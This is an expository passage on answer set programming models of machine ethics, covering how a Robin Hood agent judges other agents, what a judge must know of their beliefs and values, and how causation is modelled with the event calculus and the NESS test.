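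```
ethPrinciple(perfAct,Doer,Act,Target) :-
    possibleAction(Doer,Act,Target),
    moralAction(Doer,Act,Target),
    not -moralAction(Doer,Act,Target),
    desirableAction(Doer,Doer,Act,Target),
    not -desirableAction(Doer,Doer,Act,Target).
```

*Models for ethical autonomous agents* (Boissier, Bonnet and colleagues, 2017) explains each of the other five in one line. The table below lists all six in Robin's order of preference, with the results for the case where Paul is the only poor agent. Robin's eleven options fall into three groups.

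| Principle | The action must be | Give to Paul | Steal from Prince John, steal from Peter, court Marian | The other seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `perfAct` | possible, desired, moral | ⊥ | ⊥ | ⊥ |
| `dutNR` | possible, moral, not desired, not immoral | ⊤ | ⊥ | ⊥ |
| `desNR` | possible, desired, not immoral | ⊥ | ⊤ | ⊥ |
| `dutFst` | possible, moral, not immoral | ⊤ | ⊥ | ⊥ |
| `nR` | possible, not undesirable, not immoral | ⊤ | ⊤ | ⊤ |
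| `desFst` | possible, not undesirable | ⊥ | ⊤ | ⊥ |

The other seven are giving to Little John, Marian, Prince John or Peter, stealing from Little John or Marian, and waiting. The last row doesn't fit its description. Any action that passes `nR` is possible and not undesirable, so all eleven should also pass `desFst`. The results make sense if `desFst` requires that the agent wants to do the action.

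Five facts, such as `prefEthics(robin_hood,perfAct,dutNR)`, state Robin's preferences between neighbouring principles, and another rule extends the order to all pairs. Two rules then produce the judgement:

```
existBetter(Low,Doer,Act,Target) :-
    ethPrinciple(Low,Doer,Act,Target),
    ethPrinciple(High,Doer,OtherAct,OtherTarget),
    prefEthics(Doer,High,Low).

ethicalJudgment(Principle,Doer,Act,Target) :-
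    ethPrinciple(Principle,Doer,Act,Target),
    not existBetter(Principle,Doer,Act,Target).
```

An action is rightful if it satisfies some principle and no action satisfies a more preferred one. Giving to Paul satisfies `dutNR`. Only `perfAct` ranks higher, and none of the eleven options satisfies it, so the program derives `ethicalJudgment(dutNR,robin_hood,give,paul)`. Robin should therefore give to Paul, although he has no desire to. Stealing from Prince John satisfies `desNR`, but giving to Paul satisfies the more preferred `dutNR`, so `existBetter` holds and the theft is not rightful. Every other option fails in the same way.

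### Ties and conflicts in the program

The two judgement rules omit the tie-break that settled Ben's case. They classify as rightful every action that satisfies the most preferred principle that any action satisfies. If Ben's table replaces Robin's, telling the truth and refusing both satisfy P3, which no principle outranks, so both are rightful. An agent that used this program with Ben's principles to judge others would therefore approve of Ben if he told Carl where Ana was.

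Three rules are enough to compare actions lexicographically. Here `passes(X,P)` means that action `X` passes principle `P`, and `prefer(Q,P)` means that `Q` ranks above `P`:

```
ahead(X,Y,P) :- passes(X,Q), act(Y), not passes(Y,Q), prefer(Q,P).
beaten(X)    :- act(X), passes(Y,P), not passes(X,P), not ahead(X,Y,P).
rightful(X)  :- act(X), not beaten(X).
```

One action beats another if it passes a principle that the other fails, unless the other passes a more preferred principle that the first fails. Refusing beats telling the truth because both pass P3, the more preferred principle, but only refusing passes P2. Telling the truth beats lying because lying fails P3, and no action beats refusing.

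In their 2017 article, Cointe and colleagues require the preference order to be total, so it must rank every pair of principles. They also rewrite `existBetter` for Jason, a programming language for BDI agents, and describe the result as lexicographic. The new rule is more lenient because it rejects an action under a principle only if some action satisfies a more preferred principle and *fails* the current one. All three of Ben's answers pass P1, so the rule cannot reject lying under P1 and approves all three. On Robin's table it approves all eleven options, because they all pass `nR`.

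The ASP program cannot represent an action as both moral and immoral, since no answer set may contain both `moralAction(robin_hood,give,paul)` and its strong negation. The `perfAct` rule already checks that an action is moral, so its further check that the action isn't immoral, `not -moralAction`, never makes a difference. If Robin adopted another rule that made gifts to the poor immoral, perhaps because they encourage dependence, the program would have no answer set, and he would lose all his judgements. The Jason version stores "moral" and "immoral" as two values that an action can have together, so it can represent the purchase of nuclear shares as both.

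### How Robin comes to condemn Little John

To judge somebody else, Robin needs one more belief, which records what the other agent did:

```
done(little_john,give,peter).
```

Cointe and colleagues call a judgement blind if the judging agent knows nothing about the judged agent except its behaviour. Robin then has to use his own beliefs, desires, moral rules and principles. Two rules produce his verdict:

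```
blindJudgment(Judge,ethical,Doer) :-
    done(Doer,Act,Target), Judge!=Doer,
    ethicalJudgment(_,Judge,Act,Target).

blindJudgment(Judge,unethical,Doer) :-
    done(Doer,_,_), agent(Judge), agent(Doer), Judge!=Doer,
    not blindJudgment(Judge,ethical,Doer).
```

The first rule looks for a match between what Little John did and what Robin judges right for himself. The only rightful action is giving to Paul, and Little John gave to Peter, so the rule derives nothing. The condition `not blindJudgment(robin_hood,ethical,little_john)` therefore holds, and the second rule derives that Little John is unethical. (If Robin reasons from Little John's beliefs instead, the verdict changes to ethical.)

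This verdict is harsh, since Little John only gave Peter a gift. Nothing in the program makes it wrong to give to Peter, and the gift passes `nR`, which requires that it not be immoral. Robin condemns it because he considers another action better. He would have condemned Little John for waiting too, or for stealing from Prince John, which Robin himself would like to do. The cause is the `not` in the second rule, which makes condemnation the default unless `ethicalJudgment` can be derived. A judging agent with no ethical principles would never derive it, and so would condemn everybody who had done anything.

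Cointe and colleagues could reply that rightness is comparative. They write in their 2017 article that, under the theory of the right, an action can be called right only in relation to the other actions available. For example, the starving orphan's theft stops being right once he can get the apple honestly. That seems correct about the orphan, because his theft is bad in itself and the honest alternative removes his excuse for it. But Little John's gift needs no excuse. Even if it was not the best thing to do, that doesn't make it unethical, and the program has no separate term for an action that is merely not the best.

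Three more tests show what the two rules do in other cases.

In the first case, Little John gives to Paul and also taxes him. The gift matches Robin's rightful action, so the program classifies Little John as ethical, which blocks the rule for `unethical`. None of his other acts can then make him unethical, because the program assigns its verdict to the agent rather than to each act.

If Robin becomes poor, he can no longer give, so giving to Paul is not among his rightful actions. If Little John then gives to Paul, Robin judges him unethical for doing something Robin can't afford.

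In the final case, Paul is no longer poor, so no option is moral. The most preferred principle that any action satisfies is then `desNR`, which depends on what Robin wants. Robin judges Little John ethical if he courts Marian, because Robin would like to court her himself, and unethical if he leaves her alone and waits.

The last two results follow from using Robin's situation and desires to decide what would be right for Little John. More information about Little John would help with these, but not with the first result or the condemnation of second-best acts, which come from how the verdict rules are written.

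### Adding a "permissible" verdict

The program already contains what it needs for a milder verdict, because it distinguishes acts that are immoral from acts that are merely not moral. Bonnet's lecture includes a rule by Fiona Berreby that uses default negation in the judged agent's favour. An act is permissible under the doctrine of double effect unless the program derives one of three reasons against it:

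```
per(dde,Act) :- act(Act), not imp(dde1,Act), not imp(dde2,Act),
                not imp(dde3,Act).
```

The same idea works for Robin. These rules replace the two for `blindJudgment`:

```
best(Judge,Doer,Act,Target) :-
    done(Doer,Act,Target), Judge!=Doer,
    ethicalJudgment(_,Judge,Act,Target).

verdict(Judge,Doer,Act,Target,ethical) :-
    best(Judge,Doer,Act,Target).

verdict(Judge,Doer,Act,Target,unethical) :-
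    done(Doer,Act,Target), Judge!=Doer,
    -moral(Judge,Doer,Act,Target),
    not best(Judge,Doer,Act,Target).

verdict(Judge,Doer,Act,Target,permissible) :-
    done(Doer,Act,Target), agent(Judge), Judge!=Doer,
    not -moral(Judge,Doer,Act,Target),
    not best(Judge,Doer,Act,Target).
```

An act is ethical if it is among the judge's own best options. Any other act is unethical if the judge's morals make it immoral, and permissible if they don't. Each verdict now applies to a specific act, so giving to Paul no longer excuses taxing him.

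The 2016 paper doesn't print the rule that makes it immoral to tax Paul. If it mirrors the rule for moral acts, so that ungenerous acts towards the poor are immoral, the two versions compare as follows:

| What Little John did | Original verdict | Repaired verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Gave to Paul | Ethical | Ethical |
| Gave to Peter | Unethical | Permissible |
| Stole from Prince John | Unethical | Permissible |
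| Waited | Unethical | Permissible |
| Taxed Paul | Unethical | Unethical |

Under the repair, whether an act is ethical still depends on the agent's alternatives. The orphan's theft is immoral, but it is ethical if he had no better option and unethical otherwise.

The repair also makes a judge with few moral rules too lenient, whereas the original program made such a judge too harsh. If Robin's moral rules covered only generosity and Little John killed Peter, the repaired program would call the killing permissible, while the original would have condemned it. The remedy may lie in the 2017 article's distinction between an "amoral" act, to which morality is indifferent, and an act whose morality is unknown. If the last rule required the program to derive that an act is amoral, in place of `not -moral(Judge,Doer,Act,Target)`, Robin would have no verdict on the killing until somebody gave him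 a rule about it. The programmer would then have to list the harmless acts, which is tedious, but an agent that will punish others based on its verdicts should probably be able to withhold judgement when it lacks a relevant rule.

### Stated limits and the source code

Cointe and colleagues acknowledge that the model is simple. It has no degrees of desire, capability or rightfulness, so giving to Peter and robbing Paul are equally far from what Robin should have done. It treats behaviour as single, immediate actions, not longer plans. They call the program's ethical principles naive and say that such principles need a more precise definition to capture philosophers' theories. In the 2017 article, they add that they haven't experimented with uncertain consequences, and suggest adding causal reasoning to the model. The model doesn't cover how one agent would learn another's beliefs or principles.

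The 2017 article tests the model on a larger problem than Robin's eleven options, but only as a way for agents to choose their own actions. In a simulated stock market, ethical agents with environmental values traded alongside agents that only speculated and agents that traded at random. Over ten half-hour runs, the ethical agents never traded shares in EDF, which produces nuclear power, and 49% of their trades were in Legrand, whose label they counted in its favour. Both results are what one would expect from their moral rules. The test shows that the process can run inside a working agent, but not that its judgements of other agents are sound.

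The published listings omit several parts of the Robin Hood program, including five of the six principles and the conditions for every action except giving. The 2016 paper links to a copy of the full source code on a file-hosting service, and Boissier and colleagues link to another on the website of ETHICAA, the French research project behind the model. ETHICAA's *Software* page lists the program as "An ethical Robin Hood agent (2015)" and gives its requirements as Unix and DLV, an ASP solver. The file may no longer be available, but that page is the most promising place to look for the missing rules, including the one that would show what `desFst` requires.

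## What the judge must know about the mind and values of the judged

Robin condemned Little John for giving to Peter, whom Robin takes to be rich. In the example by Cointe and colleagues, Little John thinks that Peter is poor and Paul is rich. When the programmers replace Robin's beliefs with Little John's and change nothing else, giving to Peter becomes a moral action. It satisfies `dutNR`, and no option satisfies a more preferred principle. Little John's action now matches what Robin would judge right for himself, so the verdict changes from unethical to ethical.

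### Five grades of judgement

Cointe and colleagues sort the information a judging agent can use about another agent into three groups: the other agent's situation, its theory of the good and its theory of the right. The judging agent uses none of this information in a blind judgement, one group in a partially informed judgement, and all three in a fully informed judgement.

| Judgement | What the judge borrows | What the verdict establishes | Possible use |
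|---|---|---|---|
| Blind | Nothing | Whether the judge approves of the act as things look to the judge | Judging strangers that can't or won't communicate |
| Partially informed (situation) | Beliefs, desires, available actions | Whether the judge would approve of the act in the other's position | Excusing honest mistakes |
| Partially informed (theory of the good) | Moral values and rules, available actions | Whether the act is moral under the other's code | Judging a physician by the medical code |
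| Partially informed (theory of the right) | Ethical principles and their order | Whether the other's principles pick out the same action as the judge's | Predicting how the other would judge oneself |
| Fully informed | All of the above | Whether the other did what its own values and principles require | Checking an agent against the ethics it professes |

In each case, the judge can compare the act with two sets, the moral actions and the rightful actions.

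Cointe and colleagues give the physician as an example of an agent whose role brings special duties. To judge a physician by those duties, the judge also needs to know which actions are available to her, because moral rules can name specific actions. For example, the judge can't apply a rule about prescribing drugs if its program has no action called `prescribe`.

An agent can use another agent's theory of the right to predict that agent's moral judgements. If Ben knows Kant's principles, he can apply them to his own situation and find out, before telling the lie, that Kant will condemn it.

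The judge can either borrow each of the three groups or keep its own, which gives eight combinations. The table names only five. In the other three, the judge borrows two groups. Someone judging a physician might well want one of these, using her code and the facts she knew at the bedside but keeping their own view of how far self-interest may compete with duty. Cointe and colleagues allow for this, noting that when the judge borrows a theory, the two agents may or may not share a situation.

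The Little John program takes less from Little John than the model allows. It replaces Robin's beliefs with Little John's, but its verdict rule still checks for an action that would be rightful for Robin. If Little John knew Robin to be poor, Robin would therefore still condemn the gift. To prevent this, the program would have to work out which actions are rightful when Little John is the one acting.

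### Keeping both views of Peter

The swap also removes Robin's own view of Peter. The fact `poor(peter)` doesn't record who believes it, so the program can represent only one agent's view of Peter at a time. After the swap, Robin can conclude that Little John acted ethically, but not that Little John made a mistake. Robin needs to know about the mistake to correct it or to get some money to Paul.

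Naming the believer solves this problem:

```
believes(robin_hood,rich(peter)).
believes(little_john,poor(peter)).
done(little_john,give,peter).

mistake(Judge,Doer,Target) :-
    done(Doer,give,Target),
    believes(Doer,poor(Target)),
    believes(Judge,rich(Target)).
```

The program derives `mistake(robin_hood,little_john,peter)`, and Robin keeps his own beliefs. Ben's mistake about Carl has the same structure. With both beliefs in the program, a judge can derive that the truth was the wrong thing to say and that Ben thought it harmless. Exchanging `poor` and `rich` in the rule would make it find the opposite case, in which somebody helps a poor man he takes for rich, hoping to win his favour.

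### The consistent villain

If blind judgement is unfair because it ignores the other agent's mind, the obvious remedy is to borrow everything. But suppose Prince John holds this moral rule:

```
moral(prince_john,Doer,tax,Target) :- agent(Doer), agent(Target).
```

Prince John taxes Paul, knowing that Paul is poor. He wants to be rich, the tax makes him richer, and his own rule makes it moral. If he ranks the principles as Robin does, the tax passes `perfAct` and a fully informed judge finds him ethical. But if he even once spares Paul the tax out of pity, the same judge finds him unethical, because he didn't do a perfect act that was available to him.

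Cointe and colleagues describe fully informed judgement as a check that an agent's behaviour conforms to what the judge knows of that agent's theories of the good and the right. By that description the result is correct, because Prince John does what he believes in, and the check would catch a hypocrite who didn't. But the program uses the same word, `ethical`, for an act that Robin approves of and for an act that only Prince John approves of. An agent that decides whom to punish needs to know which kind of act it is dealing with, so the verdict should at least record whose beliefs and whose values it used.

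The judge could also examine Prince John's values directly. Boissier and colleagues distinguish verifying that another agent follows its own ethics from judging that ethics by comparison. For the comparison, Cointe and colleagues suggest checking whether the other agent's moral rules contradict the judge's. This check would flag Prince John, whose rule approves of taxing the poor, but it would also flag a physician who keeps a patient's secret when the judge's own rules require telling the family. The difference is presumably that patients have good reason to want physicians to keep secrets, whereas Paul has no reason to want Prince John to tax him. The model doesn't represent such reasons, so the programmer would have to supply a list of the codes that the judge should respect.

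### Their beliefs, the judge's values

A judge that uses the other agent's beliefs but keeps its own values correctly clears Little John, who thought Peter was poor, and condemns Prince John, who knew Paul was poor. This seems the best setting for most cases in which agents share no special role, but it is wrong for the physician, who should be judged by her own code.

It is harder to decide whether the judge should also borrow the judged agent's desires. A judge that ignores Little John's desires may blame him, as Robin did, for leaving Marian alone. But a judge that borrows them will approve of any unpleasant wish that its moral rules do not cover.

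People judge in more than one of these ways too. As Critcher, Helzer and Tannenbaum point out in *Moral character evaluation*, people evaluate others partly by what led them to act, and they have to infer this because states of mind aren't directly observable. According to Kupfer, Fessler and colleagues (2026), in *Mental states*, people take a wrongdoer's intentions into account when the expected benefits, such as accuracy and better coordination later, outweigh the mental effort and social risks. Their judgements therefore range from ones that depend fully on the other's mind to ones that effectively ignore it. This trade-off is a fair defence of ignoring the other's mind where little is at stake and information is hard to get. Kupfer and colleagues also report that people give more weight to signs that a harm was unintended when the culprit is a relative than when he is a stranger, a habit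 that designers of a machine judge have no reason to copy.

### Ignorance that doesn't excuse

If the judge relies on the agent's own beliefs, false beliefs excuse the agent no matter how it acquired them. Prince John could tell his tax collectors never to mention who is poor, and then tax Paul, sincerely believing that Paul can pay. Some philosophers hold that ignorance always excuses. Others think that someone who avoids finding out is at least as much to blame as someone who knows.

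A programmer who takes the stricter view can add a condition to the excuse:

```
excused(Judge,Doer,Target) :-
    mistake(Judge,Doer,Target),
    not careless(Doer,Target).

careless(Doer,Target) :-
    could_ask(Doer,Target),
    not asked(Doer,Target).
```

On the facts so far, Little John is excused. He loses the excuse if the judge learns that he could have asked Peter about his finances, and regains it if the judge learns that he did ask. Each `not` assigns a burden of proof. The judge has to establish that asking was possible, and then Little John has to establish that he asked.

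These rules treat any unasked question as carelessness, which is too strict. Nobody expects Little John to go through Peter's accounts before giving him a coin, but we do expect a man to look carefully before he shoots someone. How much an agent should find out is a moral question that depends on what is at stake, and the judge needs further rules to answer it. The judge may also need to know what the agent believed earlier. If Prince John suspected that Paul was poor when he gave his order to the tax collectors, he should be blamed for the order, but the Robin Hood program cannot represent what he believed at different times.

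Boissier and colleagues use a definition of responsibility from psychology that includes awareness of an act's negative consequences and appreciation of its wrongness. On a strict reading, neither version of Prince John is responsible, because one isn't aware that he is harming Paul and the other sincerely thinks that taxing the poor is moral. Many people would excuse neither of them. Researchers in this field have not settled when an agent is responsible for what it believes, and Bonnet lists "epistemic responsibility" among the issues they still have to address.

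### Working out what somebody believed

So far, the judge has simply been given Little John's beliefs. Cointe and colleagues mention common knowledge, communication and inference as possible sources, but develop none of them. The shared vocabulary of values is of limited help, because an agent that borrows a moral rule about generosity must also borrow the value supports that go with it.

A judge can derive an agent's beliefs from what the agent saw. Balduccini, Gelfond and colleagues do this in *An Answer Set Programming Framework for Reasoning about Agents' Beliefs*, using an ASP program that contains dated observations and defaults about what people normally believe in given circumstances. An observation counts as true until a later one contradicts it. If two defaults lead to opposite beliefs and neither takes priority, the program adopts neither belief.

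They apply it to a killing. Bob is walking in a good part of town when a menacing stranger appears with a knife, and Bob shoots him dead. The police discover that the knife is fake. Under a simplified law, Bob acted in self-defence if he believed that he was in imminent danger. The program has three defaults, in order of priority:

1. A person facing a menacing stranger with a knife that is fake does not believe that he is in danger.
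2. A person facing a menacing stranger with a knife believes that he is in danger.
3. A person in a good part of town does not believe that he is in danger.

The default about fake knives applies only if Bob noticed that the knife was fake. If he didn't notice, the program derives that he believed he was in danger, and if he did, it derives the opposite. The judge learns what Bob observed from a reliable witness who saw events from Bob's perspective, which few real judges have.

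The defaults describe normal people, so the program derives the belief that a normal person would have formed in Bob's place. An unusually nervous Bob might have been terrified of a knife that he could see was plastic. This is a weakness if the judge wants to know what Bob really thought, but it could help with careless ignorance, because it gives the judge a standard to compare an agent's beliefs against. If Prince John has seen Paul begging, a normal person in his place would believe that Paul is poor, and John's claim to have thought otherwise counts against him. The standard doesn't help if John made sure never to see Paul.

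### When the report is false

If a judge excuses mistakes, wrongdoers have a reason to claim they made one. Suppose Little John knew that Peter was rich but tells Robin he thought Peter was poor. A judge that copies his report into its program will clear him. A judge that uses fully informed judgement is even easier to fool, because an agent can also invent the moral code it claims to follow.

*Reasoning about Truthfulness of Agents Using Answer Set Programming* (Son, Pontelli and colleagues, 2015) describes an earlier version of the same framework that addresses this problem. The observer judges agents by what they do, not by what they say. In one example, John says that he comes from a poor family. At first, nothing supports or contradicts him, so his statement is undecided. Then the observer learns that John attends an expensive college, whose students normally come from rich families,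 and the program classifies the statement as false. Later the observer learns that John has a scholarship for students in financial hardship. The default about the college now conflicts with the default about scholarships, so the statement is undecided again. If the programmer gives priority to the default about scholarships, the program classifies the statement as true.

Son and colleagues treat the news about the college as a reason to conclude that John lied. Balduccini and colleagues, the same four researchers, later say only that the observer can't accept the statement as truthful. The later wording is more careful, because a false statement is a lie only if the speaker doesn't believe it. To call John a liar, the observer would also need to know what he believes about his family.

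Later evidence can show that a report is false even if there was no reason to doubt it at first. In one cyberattack example, a sensor reports that a motor is not overheating, and then a nearby thermostat sounds an alarm. The program assumes that the room is hot. When it is told that it is winter, it drops this assumption, concludes that the motor is overheating, and rejects the sensor's report. Balduccini and colleagues write that the program believes the report until it is told about winter. By their own definition it should be undecided then, since no rule derives that the motor is cool. Likewise, if nothing contradicts Little John's claim about Peter, the judge has no reason to reject it but hasn't confirmed it either, so the programmer has to decide whether an uncontradicted excuse is good enough.

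A judge can also look for evidence. Son and colleagues define a "supporter" of a statement as a set of observations that would help the observer establish that it is true, and a "denial" as a set that would help establish that it is false. Robin could use these to work out what to investigate before reaching a verdict. For example, he might ask whether Little John recently tried to borrow money from Peter.

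### One act, several possible minds

When there is no report at all, the judge has to work backwards from the act. Montes, Osman and Sierra, in *Combining Theory of Mind and Abduction for Cooperation Under Imperfect Information*, built agents that do this for the sake of cooperation. They combine abduction with theory of mind, which is the ability to understand other people's mental states, to derive the motives behind their partners' actions. In ASP, choice rules can generate the possible beliefs and motives, and a constraint can remove those that don't explain the act. Here is a small version for the gift to Peter:

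```
1 { thinks(peter_poor); thinks(peter_rich) } 1.
1 { wants(to_help); wants(a_favour) } 1.

explained :- thinks(peter_poor), wants(to_help).
explained :- thinks(peter_rich), wants(a_favour).
:- not explained.
```

The numbers around the brackets make the solver pick exactly one item from each pair. Two of the four combinations remain. In one answer set, Little John is helping a man he believes is poor, and in the other he is trying to win the favour of a man he believes is rich. If Robin applies his original rules to each answer set, Little John is ethical in one and unethical in the other. Cautious reasoning then gives no verdict, and brave reasoning gives both.

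Balduccini and colleagues leave the choice between these policies to the application, but their definition of a true or false statement follows the cautious one. To check that a conclusion holds in every answer set, they add a constraint that forbids it and run the solver. If no answer set remains, every answer set contained the conclusion, and a second run confirms that there was at least one. Under this policy, Robin would wait for more evidence. If he learned that Little John gave the money in secret, which wins nobody's favour, he could add the constraint `:- wants(a_favour).` and clear Little John.

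Answer sets don't show which explanation is more likely. Bayesian models do. In *Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind* (2024), an observer considers combinations of goals, beliefs and plans that could lie behind an agent's actions and gives each a probability. *Understanding Epistemic Language with a Language-augmented Bayesian Theory of Mind* (2024) sets out the underlying model, in which an agent's choice of action depends on its belief *b* and its goal *g*, and on the real state of the world only through what it believes. If beliefs and goals are independent, the probability of a combination after seeing an action *a* is:

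*P*(*b*, *g* | *a*) ∝ *P*(*a* | *b*, *g*) × *P*(*b*) × *P*(*g*)

Suppose Robin thinks there is a 20% chance that Little John thought Peter was poor and a 90% chance that he wanted to help. Robin is also certain that either of the surviving combinations would have led to the gift. The charitable explanation then has a weight of 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 and the self-interested one 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08, so the charitable one has a probability of 0.18 / 0.26, or about 69%. This is more informative than two answer sets, but it depends on Robin's prior opinion of Little John, so a judge who thought worse of him would reach a harsher verdict from the same gift.

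In both approaches, the judge can only find explanations on its list, but language models could make the list longer. *AutoToM* (2025) prompts a language model to propose several hypotheses about a character's goal, such as wanting to help others or wanting to hinder them. *UserHarness* (2026) gives a language model explicit rules for tracking beliefs. One of them puts into English the substitution that cleared Little John: agents act from their current beliefs and goals, "not hidden truth".

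Some judgements depend on what the judged agent believes about other people's beliefs. If honesty includes correcting people who are wrong, then a judge can't decide whether Little John was dishonest to keep quiet without knowing what he thought the other person believed. *Using Answer Set Programming to model multi-agent scenarios involving agents' knowledge* (Baral, Gelfond and colleagues) and *Modelling Multi-Agent Epistemic Planning in ASP* (Burigana, Fabiano and colleagues, 2020) show how ASP can represent what agents know or believe about each other, though their aim is planning and not moral judgement. The programming language memo, in *Theories of Mind as Domain-Specific Languages of Thought* (2026), is a probabilistic counterpart. In one of its examples, Zoe runs into Ali at a bar, infers where he probably works, and uses this to guess which bar he will choose the next day.

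### Inferring values from the acts they should judge

Inferring an agent's beliefs and goals from an act creates a problem when those inferences are then used to judge the same act. Robin can infer from the gift that Little John thought Peter was poor only by assuming that Little John wanted to help, and vice versa. If Robin already thinks well of Little John, he will clear him, but that verdict will depend very little on the gift.

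The problem is worse with values. Suppose Robin infers Prince John's moral code from his taxes by assuming that Prince John does what he thinks is right. If Robin then makes a fully informed judgement, he can hardly fail to find that the taxes conform to the code, since he constructed the code to fit them. A judge who infers values this way can never find that an agent is a hypocrite.

The judge can avoid this by using separate evidence for the values and for the verdict. It might learn that Little John is generous from his earlier gifts to people everyone knew to be poor, then use that knowledge to interpret his gift to Peter. For a physician, the evidence is easier to find, because her profession published its code before she acted.

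## What the judge must know about causes, alternatives and intentions

A judge that knows what Ben believed and valued can still be wrong about what his reply caused. Suppose he told Carl where Ana was hiding. If Carl had already seen her through the window, she would have died whatever Ben said, and if Carl decided not to kill her, nobody died. Before blaming Ben for a death, the judge has to know whether he helped cause it, what else he could have done, and whether he wanted it to happen. Research in ASP has made the most progress on causes. The best-developed measures of blame and intention come from outside ASP, though a programmer can write parts of them in ASP.

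### From an act to its consequences

Many of the early moral programs contain the consequences of each act as facts. Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia (2015), in *Modelling Moral Reasoning and Ethical Responsibility with Logic Programming*, wanted the program to derive them. They used the event calculus, a logic of events and of the facts that events start and stop. A fact that can change over time is a "fluent". In shortened form, these are the main rules of the version in their later paper, *A Declarative Modular Framework for Representing and Applying Ethical Principles* (2017):

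```
holds(F,T+1) :- occurs(E,T), effect(E,F).
holds(F,T+1) :- holds(F,T), not clipped(F,T).
clipped(F,T) :- occurs(E,T), effect(E,neg(F)).
```

An event's effects hold from the next moment until another event ends them. Thanks to `not clipped`, the programmer doesn't have to list everything that an event leaves unchanged. Some events are actions, which happen only if an agent performs them. Others, such as a trolley rolling on to the next stretch of track, are automatic and happen as soon as their preconditions hold.

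The 2015 program applies this to trolley cases. When somebody pushes a person in front of the trolley, its output includes these lines:

```
occurs(push(group3,main(2)),0).
occurs(crash(group3,main(2)),2).
prevents(crash(group3,main(2)),crash(group1,main(4))).
impermissible(push(group3,main(2)),0).
```

The push happens at time 0 and the crash at time 2, and this crash prevents a second one further down the track. The harm is therefore the means to the good result, and the doctrine of double effect forbids using harm in this way. Pereira and Saptawijaya had to write into their program which endings counted as intentional killings, whereas here the link between the harm and the rescue comes from the trolley's movements.

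### Four models and three treatments

The 2017 framework divides a moral judgement among four models. An action model computes what happens and a causal model computes which events led to which, and neither contains any ethics. A model of the good gives events positive or negative weights, and a model of the right classifies actions as permissible or impermissible. A judge can replace one model and keep the other three, for instance to find out whether it disagrees with Ben about the facts or about morality.

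Berreby and colleagues apply eight principles to the case of a doctor choosing between three experimental treatments. Out of 100 patients, Alpha cures 15 and kills 20, Beta cures 30 and kills 25, and Gamma cures 50 and kills 30. But 30 of Gamma's cures depend on organs from the 30 patients it kills. They run the program with two models of the good, one based on the value of helpfulness and one on the right to life.

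| Principle | Permitted if helpfulness is the good | Permitted if respect for life is the good |
|---|---|---|
| No purely harmful acts | All three | All three |
| Least bad worst consequence | Alpha | Alpha |
| Benefits at least equal costs | Beta, Gamma | All three |
| Act utilitarianism | Gamma | Alpha |
| Rule utilitarianism | All three | All three |
| Ban on killing | None | None |
| Kant's ban on using people as mere means | None | None |
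| Double effect | Beta | Alpha, Beta |

Act utilitarianism picks the action with the best total consequences. Under helpfulness, the totals are cures minus deaths, which gives −5 for Alpha, 5 for Beta and 20 for Gamma, so it picks Gamma, the deadliest treatment. Under the right to life, any event that involves people without violating the right counts as good, including leaving a patient no better and no worse. Alpha does this to 65 patients, and the totals become 60 for Alpha, 50 for Beta and 40 for Gamma, so it picks Alpha, the least deadly treatment. Both runs use the same theory of the right, and the verdicts differ only because the programmer defined a good event differently.

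The rule for Kant's principle is too strict. It forbids any act that leads to an event involving people unless that event is the act's aim. Since the doctor's aim is to cure, a treatment that cured 99 patients and had no effect on the hundredth would be impermissible.

Berreby and colleagues intend the framework for appraising other agents as well as for choosing actions. Its verdicts, however, have no place for an agent. The fact `performs(sim1,doctor,give(alpha),0)` names the doctor, but the conclusion `imp(benCosts,give(alpha))` names only the principle and the treatment. One more rule would connect them:

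```
did_wrong(D,A,P) :- performs(S,D,A,T), imp(P,A).
```

This is enough to judge whether an action is wrong, but not whether the agent is to blame. The framework attaches aims to actions, so a doctor who gives Gamma to obtain organs and one who doesn't know where the organs come from receive the same verdict. When applying the doctrine of double effect, it doesn't use the aims but treats every harm that leads to a good result as intended. Berreby and colleagues acknowledge that they handle intention only implicitly.

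### When either of two acts would have been enough

Programs without a causal model sometimes compare the world before and after an act and attribute every change to the agent. In an example from *Action Languages Based Actual Causality for Computational Ethics* (Sarmiento, Inoue and colleagues, 2022), a hitman shoots one of the people on the track before the trolley turns, and such a program wrongly attributes the death to the person at the lever.

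Lawyers often use the but-for test, under which an act caused a harm if the harm would not have happened without the act. Saptawijaya and Pereira's counterfactual programs rely on the same idea. The test fails when two acts are each enough to produce the harm, as in a case that Sarmiento and colleagues use throughout their paper.

Two factories, one making speakers and the other making life-saving medicines, stand near a lake that supplies a village with drinking water. Wastewater from either factory can pollute the lake beyond what the village's water plant can handle. A treatment plant normally cleans the medicine factory's wastewater, but it is out of order. The automated agents that run the factories start production at the same moment, and the village loses its drinking water. If either factory had stayed shut, the village would still have lost its water because of the other, so by the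 but-for test neither factory caused the harm.

Sarmiento and colleagues use the legal scholar Richard Wright's NESS test, under which an act is a cause if it is a necessary element of a set of actual conditions that was sufficient for the harm. Wastewater from the speaker factory is sufficient by itself. Wastewater from the medicine factory is a necessary part of another sufficient set, which also includes the broken treatment plant, so both factories are causes.

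*Action Languages Based Actual Causality in Ethical Decision Making Contexts* first adapted the test to an action language, which, like the event calculus, describes events and their effects over time. In that definition, a set of events *C* directly causes a condition *ψ* to hold at time *t*<sub>ψ</sub> if there is a set of facts *W* such that:

1. *W* is enough to make *ψ* true, and no smaller part of *W* is.
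2. *W* divides into parts *W*<sub>1</sub>, …, *W*<sub>k</sub>, one for each time *t*<sub>i</sub> at which events in *C* happened. The events at *t*<sub>i</sub> make *W*<sub>i</sub> true, and no smaller selection of them would.
3. Each *W*<sub>i</sub> stays true from then until *t*<sub>ψ</sub>.

In symbols, the second condition requires *S*(*t*<sub>i</sub>) ▷ *C*(*t*<sub>i</sub>) ⊨ *W*<sub>i</sub>. Here *S*(*t*<sub>i</sub>) is the state of the world at that time, ▷ updates it with the events' effects, and ⊨ means the result makes *W*<sub>i</sub> true. If *W*<sub>i</sub> was already true, the smallest selection of events that meets this condition is empty, so an event that changes nothing is not a cause.

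Automatic events have causes too. The program therefore repeats the search for whatever triggered them, and works backwards until it reaches actions or the start of the story. For the two factories, the story runs as follows:

| Time | Event | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Both factories start production | Both produce wastewater |
| 1 | Wastewater flows into the lake | The lake is too polluted |
| 2 | The water plant fails | The village has no water |

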